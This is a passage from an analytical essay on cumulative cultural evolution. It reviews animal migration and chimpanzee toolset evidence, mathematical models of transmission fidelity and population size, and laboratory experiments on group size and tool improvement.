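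The ecologist Brett Jesmer and colleagues compared old and new herds in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?* (2018). According to National Geographic, they put GPS collars on 129 sheep from herds at least two centuries old, 80 sheep that officials had recently moved, and 189 moose. In the old herds, 65 to 100 percent of the sheep migrated. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bighorn Sheep and Moose Learn Migration Then Pass Knowledge on* reports that less than 9 percent of the moved sheep migrated, and that those had joined existing herds. Over several decades, the new herds became better at tracking plant growth and began to migrate.

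The moved sheep came from migratory stock, so genes probably don't explain the delay. Most likely, each generation learned the route from its elders and improved it a little. But nobody has watched this happen, and Jesmer, Fugate and Kauffman (2025) still call the cultural explanation a hypothesis that deserves more testing in *On the interface between cultural transmission, phenotypic diversity, demography and the conservation*.

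Humpback whale songs become more complex for a time, then lose complexity when a "revolutionary" new song replaces the old one, according to Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. It is hard to say whether a more complex song is an improvement, whereas a sheep that arrives when the grass is fresh clearly eats better.

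The strongest candidates for cumulative culture among apes are toolsets, several tools used in sequence. In the Congo region, chimpanzees dig a tunnel to an underground termite nest with a stout stick. They then pull a plant stem through their teeth to fray its tip into a brush, thread it down the tunnel and eat the termites that bite it. Tools like these rot, so they leave no archaeological record of how they developed.

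In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024) compared genetic markers of past migration with records of chimpanzee foraging behaviour from 35 sites across Africa. If chimpanzees could easily reinvent a behaviour, its distribution should have little to do with past migration. According to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, toolsets were more strongly linked across distant populations than simple tools were. Where one site had a toolset and another had only its simpler components, the markers indicated that females, who leave home at maturity, had once moved between them.

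That fits the idea that chimpanzees built complex techniques from simple ones and carried them to new groups. But related populations may also share inherited tendencies or similar habitats, and the sequence of inventions is still an inference. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* makes the same criticism of earlier field evidence. Gunasekaram and colleagues themselves describe chimpanzee cumulative culture as "incipient".

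### Why the improvement stops

Some traditions stop improving because there is nothing left to improve. Pairs of homing pigeons fly more direct routes over successive "generations" when experimenters keep replacing the more experienced bird with a novice. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (Dalmaijer, 2024) reports the same improvement in simulated birds that did only four things: head roughly for home, stay near their partner, remember landmarks and avoid sharp turns. The novice remembered no route, so when it strayed from the veteran's path it tended to stray towards home, and it pulled the veteran with it.

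Dalmaijer measured efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance flown, so it can't exceed 1. Under the most favourable settings, efficiency rose by 0.09 per generation, but it hardly rose in pairs without replacement. With settings chosen for final efficiency, pairs with replacement reached 0.88 after many generations, barely above the 0.86 that solitary navigators reached at their own best settings.

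Dalmaijer distinguishes improving the use of one physical phenomenon from combining several. Making a route straighter is an improvement of the first kind. A bow combines the spring of bent wood with a string and a sharp point, and each of these can then be improved or put to other uses. Human technologies also reach limits, but people often get past them by combining different things.

Chimpanzees can combine techniques, but they may see little reason to. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a box, then watched a quicker one. Few switched while the old way worked. When the experimenters made the old way much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled individual switched. By contrast, *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*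 (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 167 children aged three to five, in which most of those who had learned an inefficient method adopted the better one. If chimpanzees switch only when their old method becomes much less efficient, an improvement could appear in a group many times and never spread.

Isolation is another possible cause. Gunasekaram and colleagues argue that only a few techniques built up among chimpanzees because their groups had limited contact, and that early humans moved between groups more. If they are right, the limit is largely social, and chimpanzees in better-connected groups might get further than any have so far.

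### Open-endedness

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from cases like these that biologists have misidentified what makes humans unique. They argue that animal cultures also accumulate, and that animals can copy accurately too. Transmission fidelity, the accuracy with which one learner copies a skill from another, can be very high in birds. Whiten and Rutz cite an estimate of over 99.9 percent for house finch song across 44 years, though it comes from fitting simulations to recordings rather than from watching finches learn.

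Morgan and Feldman also compare culture with two other forms of non-genetic inheritance. One is epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. The other is parental effects, in which parents shape their offspring by other means. For example, a new leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony. After millions of years, the ants' fungus differs genetically from its wild relatives. Changes build up in these systems too, but the buildup eventually stops.

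Of seven remaining candidates for what makes human culture special, Morgan and Feldman favour the scope of what it can vary. They call this open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new kinds of improvement without reaching a ceiling. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes a difference in breadth, with animal cultures affecting a few important activities such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures extend to clothing, table manners, storytelling and a growing range of other activities.

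Not everyone accepts that animal culture accumulates. *The transition from animal to human culture* calls it a "dead-end extension of social learning" whose traditions may last but in general don't improve. But both sides think that animal traditions stop developing early and human ones don't. They disagree about the importance of a few cases involving sheep, whales and termite probes.

### An explanation or a new name?

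Calling human culture open-ended describes its continued growth but doesn't explain it. Morgan proposes a mechanism in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?*, suggesting that animals may have trouble imagining long sequences of actions, or goals within goals. Making breakfast, for example, involves getting out the pots, measuring, cooking and serving, each with its own ordered steps. An animal that can't hold such a plan in mind can't learn it from others, however faithfully it copies them.

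This hypothesis could be right, but it needs to specify a numerical limit. A chimpanzee that chews the end of a stem into a brush to fish in a tunnel it has dug is already pursuing a goal within a goal, and Van Leeuwen's chimpanzees learned five actions in order. The limit must therefore be higher, and until someone measures it, almost any animal achievement is compatible with the hypothesis. The hypothesis also can't easily explain why Dean's chimpanzees stalled on a door, a button and a dial, a shorter sequence than other chimpanzees have learned.

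The mechanism also explains the limited depth of animal culture better than its limited breadth. Animals that can't plan ahead could still have simple customs in many areas of life. Some chimpanzees, for example, started wearing grass in their ears after one of their group did it. Why they have so few such customs needs a separate explanation. If the limit is how much a mind can hold at once, the proposal comes close to Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory that humans have a larger general capacity.

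Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, look for the answer outside the individual. Their idea is that a culture keeps growing only if its problems grow with it, as cars create a demand for roads, fuel and safer brakes. In their simulation, one string of 0s and 1s represents a society's knowledge and another its problems. They measure how well the two fit as

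E = 1 − d / L,

where *d* is the smallest number of single-digit changes, insertions or deletions that turns one string into the other and *L* is the length of the longer string. Knowledge of 0111 facing problems of 0101 needs one change in four, so E is 0.75. A good fit and harder problems both bring in more resources, which the society spends on changing either string. More elaborate knowledge also costs more to maintain when it fits badly.

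Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Unlimited growth was extremely rare, depended on accidents of history, and happened only when knowledge and problems evolved together. This result depends partly on the assumption that harder problems bring greater rewards, and we can't infer from strings of digits what a chimpanzee is able to learn. But if societies that follow the same rules can end up so different, the contrast between humans and other apes might depend less on their minds than Morgan and Feldman suppose. The reason for human open-endedness still seems to be, as Winters and Charbonneau call it, an unresolved challenge.

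Premise 2 needs rewording in any case. If improvement over generations counts as accumulation, sheep probably accumulate knowledge, yet they don't dominate anything. One such species would show that the ability to accumulate doesn't by itself lead to power. Defenders can fall back on the strict definition, under which no wild animal has an undisputed cumulative culture. Even then, the 2024 bee and chimpanzee studies suggest that the missing ingredient isn't the ability to learn what one could not invent.

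Humans must have gained a form of accumulation that continues past the point where other species' traditions level off, which is harder to attribute to a small initial advantage. A species slightly better than chimpanzees at building on old techniques might develop slightly better termite probes and then stop improving them. The argument works only if a small improvement removes the limit on accumulation or raises it enormously.

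## Mathematical models: when a small advantage becomes a large one

Mathematical models can test whether a slight improvement in learning could, in principle, lift the limit at which other species' traditions stop. A modeller writes down rules for how individuals learn, runs them for many generations, and changes one quantity at a time to measure its effect. The results depend on how realistic the rules are. In several models, small differences in learning lead to very large ones, but in most of these the large difference comes from crossing a threshold rather than from compounding.

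### How long a copied skill survives

Suppose one person knows how to weave a fish trap and has one pupil, who learns it with probability *p*. A pupil who succeeds goes on to teach one pupil of their own, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The first person certainly has the skill, the second has it with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of people who ever have it is

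1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p).

If each learner has a probability *p* of 0.90 of acquiring the skill from the previous person, the skill passes through 10 people on average, counting the first. If *p* is 0.95, it passes through 20. This small gain in reliability doubles the length of the chain because it halves the failure rate, and the chain ends at the first failure. The same gain would hardly matter to a species that copies badly, since raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.55 extends the average chain only from 2 people to 2.2.

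Extra pupils enlarge the effect. If three people in each generation try to learn the skill, each with probability p of success, it dies out only when all three fail, which has probability (1 − p)³. The skill then lasts 1,000 generations on average when p is 0.90 and 8,000 when p is 0.95.

A skill that lasts longer passes through more people, each of whom may improve it. In the model with one pupil at a time, suppose each holder has a 7 percent chance of inventing a better version, which then starts its own chain. With *p* at 0.90, a version has 10 holders on average before it disappears, so it leads to an average of 10 × 0.07 = 0.7 better versions, and improvement eventually dies out. With *p* at 0.95, the average is 1.4, so better versions can keep multiplying. The tipping point is where the chance of improving a skill equals the chance of failing to pass it on.

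Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated whole cultures. Each began with two of the ten basic skills that someone could invent from scratch. At every step, the group invented another basic skill, combined two skills, modified a skill, or lost one, with less useful skills more likely to disappear. They ran each culture for 5,000 steps and varied how often the four events happened. The loss rate was a stand-in for copying accuracy.

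Cultures built up only if losses made up half of the events or fewer, and they were much richer at a loss rate of 0.4 than at 0.5. The loss rate alone accounted for 75 percent of the variation in a combined measure of the number, complexity and usefulness of a culture's skills, and the combination rate accounted for 30 percent. The rate of invention from scratch made no significant difference. Lewis and Laland concluded that modest increases in copying accuracy can lead to cumulative culture.

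The threshold is less informative than it looks, because a culture must lose skills faster than it gains them if more than half of all events are losses. But Lewis and Laland's main result doesn't come from this arithmetic alone, since losses still mattered most in simulations where the four rates varied independently. They knew of no data on how accurately different species typically copy, so the model can't show which side of the threshold chimpanzees are on. Accurate copying also isn't enough for cumulative culture, since house finches seem to copy songs almost perfectly without building much on them.

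### Why larger groups can keep harder skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, brought in the number of learners. He designed his model to explain why Tasmania's toolkit became simpler after rising seas cut the island off, but it applies to any skill that people learn imperfectly. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most learners fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. Average skill changes in each generation by

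Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

- *z̄* is average skill, such as how straight people's arrows are, and Δ*z̄* is its change over one generation.
- *α* is how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's. It is larger for skills that are hard to copy.
- *β* is how widely the learners' results vary.
- *N* is the number of people who learn from the same pool of teachers, and ln is the natural logarithm.
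- 0.577 is Euler's constant. It comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which Henrich uses for the learners' results.

The formula adds up three effects. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* people is on average *β* ln *N* above the mean, so the average would rise by this amount if everyone copied that person perfectly. Because copying is imperfect, the most common result is *α* below that person's skill. The new average is 0.577*β* above the most common result because a few lucky learners pull it up.

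Skill holds steady when the gains equal the loss. Setting the change to zero and solving for *N* gives the critical population:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

Maintaining a skill with *α*/*β* of 8 takes about 1,670 learners, and maintaining a slightly easier one with *α*/*β* of 7 takes about 620. A smaller population gradually gets worse at the skill, even though everyone learns from the best person available. The table gives the change in average skill per generation when *β* is 1.

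| Learners | α = 7 | α = 8 | α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −1.21 | −2.21 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 | −1.52 |
| 2,000 | +1.18 | +0.18 | −0.82 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +1.09 | +0.09 |

Among 1,000 people, average skill falls by about half a unit per generation when *α* is 8. If the same people copied slightly better, so that *α* was 7, average skill would rise by about half a unit per generation, and after 20 generations the two populations would be 20 units apart. Doubling the population would also turn the loss into a gain. A species could therefore cross the threshold by copying a little better or by having more contact between groups, as Gunasekaram and colleagues think early humans had. More variation in the results of copying also helps, because the next generation copies only the luckiest mistake.

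Henrich checked that the threshold remains under some changes to the model. If learners copy their parents part of the time, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. A different distribution of results gives a similar curve.

Above the threshold, however, the formula has average skill growing at a constant rate if the population stays the same size. In the simulations of Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a programming tutorial based on Henrich's paper, average skill rises or falls in a straight line. Adding people raises the rate, but each additional person adds less than the last. With *α* at 7 and *β* at 1, a million learners improve about 15 times as fast as a thousand, while a billion improve less than twice as fast as a million. Skill would compound only if it raised its own rate of growth, for instance by feeding more people. Even if every doubling of skill doubled the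 population, each doubling would add only 0.69*β* to the gain in skill per generation.

Growth may also slow. Mesoudi (2011) argues in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that knowledge becomes harder to learn as it becomes more complex, until it stops growing. In Henrich's formula, *α* would then rise with skill. If *α* starts at 5 and rises by 0.1 for every unit of skill, 1,000 people stop improving at a skill of about 25, and 2,000 people at about 32. Here a modest advantage raises the ceiling only modestly, which would not be enough to explain human dominance.

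### When the parts of a skill depend on each other

In Henrich's model, learners always find the best teacher. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, notes that Henrich assumed this to keep the mathematics manageable, and cites work in which population size matters much less under more realistic assumptions.

In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes object that the population effect also depends on how researchers define complexity. Henrich defines a skill's complexity by how hard it is for people to copy accurately, while Querbes and colleagues define it by how much the skill's parts depend on each other. For example, some early toolmakers prepared the edge of a stone before striking off a flake, and whether the blow worked depended on how well they had prepared it.

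In their simulation, a skill has up to 50 parts, and a person does each part in one of two ways. How well a part works depends on how the person does it and, in the most complex skills, on how they do all the others. Learners tend to choose better performers as teachers, and they have a small chance of copying each part wrongly. Groups of 500 did better than groups of 10 when the parts were largely independent, but this advantage disappeared when the parts were highly interdependent. For skills with 50 parts that each depended on 30 or 40 others, and an error rate of 1 percent per part, even groups of 10,000 did not do significantly better than groups of 10.

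One reason is that small errors do a lot of damage. If a technology has 50 parts and a learner has a 1 percent chance of miscopying each one, the chance of at least one mistake is 39.5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a single mistake changes how well dozens of other parts work. Another reason is that the best performers stand out less, so learners often choose a mediocre teacher. When Querbes and colleagues let everyone find the best teacher, larger groups regained most of their advantage, unless copying was very inaccurate.

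This is a good objection to treating the population effect as a general law, but the extreme cases don't much resemble real tools. People can often change one part without disrupting the rest, as when they restring a bow. They can also throw away a failed attempt, whereas the simulated learners must keep whatever they copied. Real learners probably fall somewhere between the two versions of the simulation, since Henrich cites field and laboratory evidence that people pay special attention to skilled and successful individuals.

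Querbes and colleagues argue that archaeologists can't yet tell which definition of complexity fits the prehistoric record, so a better understanding of how parts work together might explain later advances just as well as larger populations do. They don't claim to have refuted the population effect. If better understanding does explain those advances, individual intelligence was part of the human advantage, and that advantage is harder to call small.

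The effect of contact on cultural complexity also depends on whether complexity means having many skills or being very good at a few. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, Smolla and Akçay (2019) simulated people who learn only from those they are connected to. In densely connected populations, people saw the same skills repeatedly, so they became expert at a few and lost the rest. Sparsely connected populations kept more skills but were less good at each.

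Supporters of the population effect also have to explain why some studies of real toolkits find no link with population size. In *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) suggest that rare contact between groups could hide the link. In their model, larger groups invent more tools and lose them less often, so the number of tools an isolated group keeps rises with the square of its size. A group of 200 keeps 40 tools and a group of 400 keeps 160. But if someone moves between these two groups once in several hundred time steps, bringing all their group's tools, the smaller group ends up with about 135. An isolated group would need nearly 370 people to keep that many.

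This makes the negative studies less damaging to the population effect, but it also makes the effect harder to test, because archaeologists would struggle to detect such rare visits. It also doesn't answer Querbes and colleagues, because Ben-Oren and colleagues left out any dependence between tools.

### The start-up problem

Henrich's model begins with people who already rely on copying. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) asked how a species could come to rely on copying. Henrich was on this team too, so the paper isn't an independent check on his ideas. The team assumed that bigger brains have drawbacks but can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps an animal survive and have offspring. Animals in the model can learn on their own or by copying.

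The simulation followed 50 groups, each with 10 members at the start, for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Offspring inherited their parent's brain size, tendency to copy, tendency to learn from non-parents, and ability to pick knowledgeable teachers, with occasional mutations. For an animal with no knowledge, the risk of dying before reproducing rose with the square of brain size, from 25 percent at size 50 to 100 percent at size 100. Knowledge reduced this risk, and groups with more knowledge could support more members.

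These rules can produce a feedback loop in which knowledge compounds. Knowledge supports bigger brains and larger groups. A larger group has more knowledge to copy, so natural selection favours animals that copy well and spend longer learning. These animals build up more knowledge, which supports still bigger brains.

The difficulty is getting it started, because copying pays little when nobody knows much. In the model, an animal with a brain of size *b* that learns alone acquires *ζb* on average, where *ζ* is how efficiently it learns. An animal that copies a teacher with knowledge *a* acquires *τa* on average, where *τ* is transmission fidelity. Copying is better only if

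τa > ζb.

In a population of lone learners with brains of size 10 and *ζ* of 0.5, each member knows 5 units on average. With *τ* at 0.9, someone who copies a typical member gets only 4.5. Copying beats learning alone only if the teacher knows more than about 5.6 units, and only the luckier lone learners know that much. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this a "bootstrapping problem".

Whether animals began as lone learners or copiers had a large effect on the results. A species counted as having cumulative culture if an individual had less than a 0.1 percent chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. When every animal began as a lone learner, species met this criterion only if *τ* was close to 1. When every animal began as a copier, a *τ* above 0.85 was enough under a wide range of conditions. Even then, lone learning took over at first, and copying spread again only after lone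 learners had produced knowledge worth copying.

Runaway growth had other requirements. The ancestors had to learn well enough on their own to give copiers something useful to copy, but not so well that copying was pointless. Knowledge had to improve survival a great deal, but give knowledgeable animals only slightly more offspring than others. If a few of them had most of the offspring, the population tended to evolve bigger brains for learning alone and lose the variation that would have let copying spread, and it often died out. Most simulated species continued to learn mainly on their own.

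*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) points to another obstacle. In its model, accurate copying evolves when individual learning is costly and infrequent, but it is less robust when skills are complex and problems hard, which is where accumulation would be most valuable.

The near-perfect fidelity that Muthukrishna and colleagues found necessary is probably too strict. They admit they "stacked the deck" against social learning, because some animals that tried to copy missed a second chance to learn. They also fixed fidelity in each simulation, although they suspect it would rise if it could evolve. Among simulated species that relied mainly on copying, brain size and group size correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. This supports the model only weakly, because researchers already knew of the primate correlation and have other explanations for it.

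The model makes premise 1 more believable, since a species just short of the threshold could cross it with a slight improvement in copying. But a slight improvement would be enough only because the species already met the other conditions, including individual cleverness. A species that met fewer of them would gain little from the same improvement.

### Head starts and growth rates

Once knowledge is growing, the value of a small lead depends on how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. The table compares two actors that start with 1.0 and 1.1 units of knowledge and never learn from each other, at the time when the one behind reaches 10 units. An actor's knowledge is *x*, and its growth rate is d*x*/d*t*.

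| Growth rate, dx/dt | Time until the one behind reaches 10 | Knowledge of the one ahead | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 9.0 | 10.1 | 1% |
| √x (diminishing returns) | 4.3 | 10.3 | 3% |
| x (exponential) | 2.3 | 11 | 10% |
| x² (increasing returns) | 0.9 | 110 | 1,000% |

Equal exponential growth multiplies both actors' knowledge by the same factor, so the lead stays at 10 percent. Under the *x*² rule, an actor that starts at *x*₀ has

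x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

At *t* = 0.9, that gives 1 / 0.1 = 10 for the one behind and 1.1 / 0.01 = 110 for the one ahead. At about *t* = 0.91, the leader's knowledge becomes infinite in the formula, while the other's is only 11. Nothing real can grow like that for long, so the size of the final lead would depend on what stopped the growth.

Knowledge also compounds under the √*x* rule, but the lead shrinks from 10 percent to 3 percent. A small head start therefore becomes decisive only if returns increase faster than knowledge.

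Better copying, however, is a lasting advantage, so the gap keeps growing. If two actors each start with 1 unit of knowledge and grow exponentially at rates of 1.0 and 1.1, the faster one has 26 percent more knowledge when the slower one reaches 10 units, twice as much when it reaches 1,000, and four times as much when it reaches a million. A small permanent difference in ability can thus produce a large difference in knowledge without increasing returns, given enough time and no copying between the rivals. Chimpanzees and humans roughly meet these conditions, but two groups of humans rarely do.

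It is less clear which growth rule fits human culture. Lewis and Laland modelled cultures that change faster when they have more skills. At a loss rate of 0.4, the number of skills grew exponentially if people mostly combined and modified existing skills, but levelled off if half of the new skills were invented from scratch. So the number of skills can level off even in a culture well past the threshold for accumulation.

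Some models produce faster growth partly because of what they assume about learning. In one family of models, people learn at a rate proportional to the available knowledge they don't yet have. According to *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, there is no reason this should be true in general, and without this assumption, the effort of learning can limit how much a population knows. In the model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, each learner has a fixed amount of effort and uses some of it for every level of complexity they copy. With 100 units of effort and 5 needed per level, a learner could copy at most 20 levels and would then have no effort left to invent level 21. People partly avoid this limit by specialising, so that a society knows far more than any of its members.

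Population growth since the start of farming looks more like increasing returns. A rule with d*x*/d*t* proportional to *x*^1.7 roughly reproduces both the slow growth up to 1700 and the much faster growth from then to 2024. But two intervals are very little data for fitting a rule, and this rule can't account for the expected peak in population.

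## Laboratory experiments: do larger groups of people build better tools?

In the models, a population gains skill if it is large enough and its members copy well enough. Psychologists test this on people, usually students, with transmission chains. The first participant makes something, and the next one sees the result or the instructions, tries to make a better version and passes that on. Each participant, or set of participants, counts as one "generation". According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Caldwell and Millen pioneered the method with groups of four in which newcomers kept replacing earlier members. Their participants built towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay, and the towers got taller over the generations. In another common design, the group stays the same for many rounds and its members can see each other's results.

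### Group size

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues at Montpellier divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, the students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then spent 15 rounds drawing these tools in a computer game. The game scored each tool by how much food it would catch. Most students' first tools were worse than the ones in the video. By the end, the tools in groups of 8 and 16 were as good as the video's or better. Those two group sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of extra members seemed to level off.

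Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, add that larger groups were more likely to keep both kinds of tool in use. This led to a dispute, because nets were harder to make and many groups gave them up. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a student working alone would have had an 80 percent chance of drawing the simpler arrowhead in the last round. If everyone chose independently, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* drew a net would be 0.8ⁿ, which is 64 percent for a pair and 3 percent for a group of 16. The number of groups without nets was close to the number expected from these odds.

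So larger groups could keep the net even if their members were no better at making it, because they were more likely to include someone who still could. Derex considers this the main way group size affects culture, but it helps the other members only if they learn from that person.

Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, from four research teams, that found an advantage for larger groups. In one, participants learned image editing or knot tying from either one predecessor or five, and the skills held up better with five. Another, reported in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014), used jigsaw puzzles. The number of pieces placed rose over the generations when participants saw three predecessors' puzzles, but not when they saw only one.

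Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with paper planes. They asked 543 Australian students to fold a sheet of A4 paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. From the second generation on, students first studied one or more earlier planes for 90 seconds each, with each plane's longest flight distance written beside it. The experimenters then took the planes away and gave the students five minutes to fold their own.

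| Planes each student studied | Chains | Change in flight distance over eight generations |
|---|---|---|
| Their own previous plane | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor's | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors' | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four predecessors' | 8 | −0.23 m |

Students who saw four planes had better material to work from, since the best of four first-generation planes usually flew further than a single one. Yet their chains did not improve. Fay and colleagues suggest that these students had too much to remember. People can hold about four items in working memory, and each plane takes up at least three of them: its shape, its flight distance and how to fold it. Students who had seen four planes might forget how to make the best one or confuse it with another.

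To test this, the researchers rated how closely planes resembled those of the previous generation. Resemblance fell as the number of models rose, which they took as a sign of overloaded memory. But they rated 1,449 pairs, exactly the number needed to compare every plane in each generation with every plane in the next, which suggests that they made all of those comparisons. A student who perfectly copied the best of four planes would still have made a plane unlike the other three, so average resemblance could fall even if nobody forgot anything. Students in all conditions copied the better planes more closely, and this preference was not detectably weaker in the larger groups. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy. Memory overload is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

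The two main results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Fay and colleagues point out that players in the 2013 game could use the scores to choose one teammate's design to study. Learners in Henrich's model also copy only the best. The plane folders, however, had to look at every plane, good or bad, and then work from memory. Extra people therefore seem to help when learners can easily find out who is best and ignore the rest, as in the simulations of Querbes and colleagues.

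The jigsaw result needs a different explanation, because those participants benefited from several sources at once. Perhaps the task matters, since two people's finished patches of a jigsaw fit together, while joining halves of two good planes would probably make a bad plane.

### Groups against individuals

It is harder to show that a group can make something no individual could. Derex and Boyd (2015) came closest in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, which used a computer game about building a totem pole. Players combined up to four items at a time to discover tools, which they needed to cut and decorate logs. Even a plain log took at least eight discoveries. In 45 minutes, 18 percent of people playing alone built a totem, compared with 87 percent of those in groups of six who could see each other's recipes.

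Derex and Boyd also had bots play the game by trying random combinations. The table shows average scores.

| | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

People scored 3.5 times as high as bots when playing alone and 15 times as high in groups. The compounding argument depends on this kind of amplification, in which learning from others enlarges an advantage that individuals already have. But the scoring exaggerates the effect. A discovery was worth 15 points, while totems were worth from 50 to 7,410, so players who got slightly further could score far more. A bot that guesses at random is also a poor stand-in for an ape, and the difference between it and a student isn't small.

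Henrich drew a different lesson from the 2013 experiment, telling Science News that "it's better to be social than smart." The totem game doesn't support that as a general rule, since a person playing alone scored nearly twice as much as a bot that could learn from five others. Learning from others helped players much more if they could also reason.

Groups of six also put in six times as much work as one person. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) gave 570 students the same game and compared them after equal total time. Some played in groups of two or four, and some in chains of four people with 25 minutes each. Others played alone in four 25-minute sessions on separate days, and they did best.

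One reason is that newcomers had to rebuild the tools they inherited before they could add to them. The fourth person in a chain spent 8.7 of their 25 minutes doing this. Returning individuals needed only 3.2 minutes in their fourth session, although they had more tools to rebuild. Members of groups often wasted time by trying combinations that someone else had already tried.

Derex and colleagues argue that this isn't a fair test of culture either, since the returning individuals had far more practice than anyone in a chain. They also think no experiment can show that a product is beyond what one isolated person could make in a lifetime, because the sessions are so much shorter. That seems right, and it means laboratory experiments can't show that a product meets the strict definition of cumulative culture. Still, the time lost to rebuilding matters for premise 3. It rose from 20 percent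 of the session in the second generation to 35 percent in the fourth, which is the kind of increase that stops growth in Mesoudi's model.

### Why full contact can hold a group back

Extra contact might be a burden, as extra teachers can be. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students in groups of six mix ingredients into a remedy for a virtual virus. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines, A and B. After three steps, players could go further only by combining the latest ingredients from both lines.

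In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 tries. In the other twelve, which were only partly connected, members worked in pairs for the first 36 tries. After that, one person at a time visited another pair for three tries and then returned to their own.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step of line A | 50% | 92% |
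| Reached the third step of line B | 33% | 67% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Students usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery, so a whole group soon followed whichever line had raised scores first. Exploring the other line then meant lower scores for a while, and nobody persisted with it. On average, these groups had found their best remedy by the 35th try and made no progress in the second half of the game. The separate pairs often followed different lines, and visitors later brought the two lines together. All seven groups that reached both third steps went on to combine them.

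Separation didn't always help. In three of the partly connected groups, all the pairs happened to choose the same line, so they had nothing to combine. The game also rewarded diversity by design, and players could copy an ingredient without practice. As Derex and Boyd acknowledge, small isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose skills more often. Too little contact could therefore be as harmful as too much, which is consistent with the idea that isolation holds chimpanzee cultures back.

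Results differ on other tasks. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd think this is because a player stuck in a poor area could jump anywhere on the map, whereas a technology usually depends on earlier discoveries. But discoveries also built on each other in the totem game, where the average scores of partly and fully connected groups of six did not differ significantly.

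The best amount of contact probably depends on how hard a skill is to learn. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that difficult skills need dense networks because learners must see them many times, while a few contacts may be enough to spread simple ones. The best amount also depends on how success is measured, as in Smolla and Akçay's simulations. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a model in which more connections always raised the highest level of development, but the average payoff peaked at an intermediate number of connections.

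### Improvement without understanding

In a 2019 experiment in Lille, Derex and colleagues tested whether people need to understand a tool to improve it. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, while weights high on the downhill side help it start quickly, so the best setting is a compromise. Each student had five tries, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

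Average speed rose from about 124 metres per hour at the end of the first generation to 146 at the end of the fifth, out of a possible 154. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth 4.5, so the students' understanding of the physics apparently had not improved with the wheels.

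In a second set of chains, students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, but their wheels improved no faster. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood that one better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of settings.

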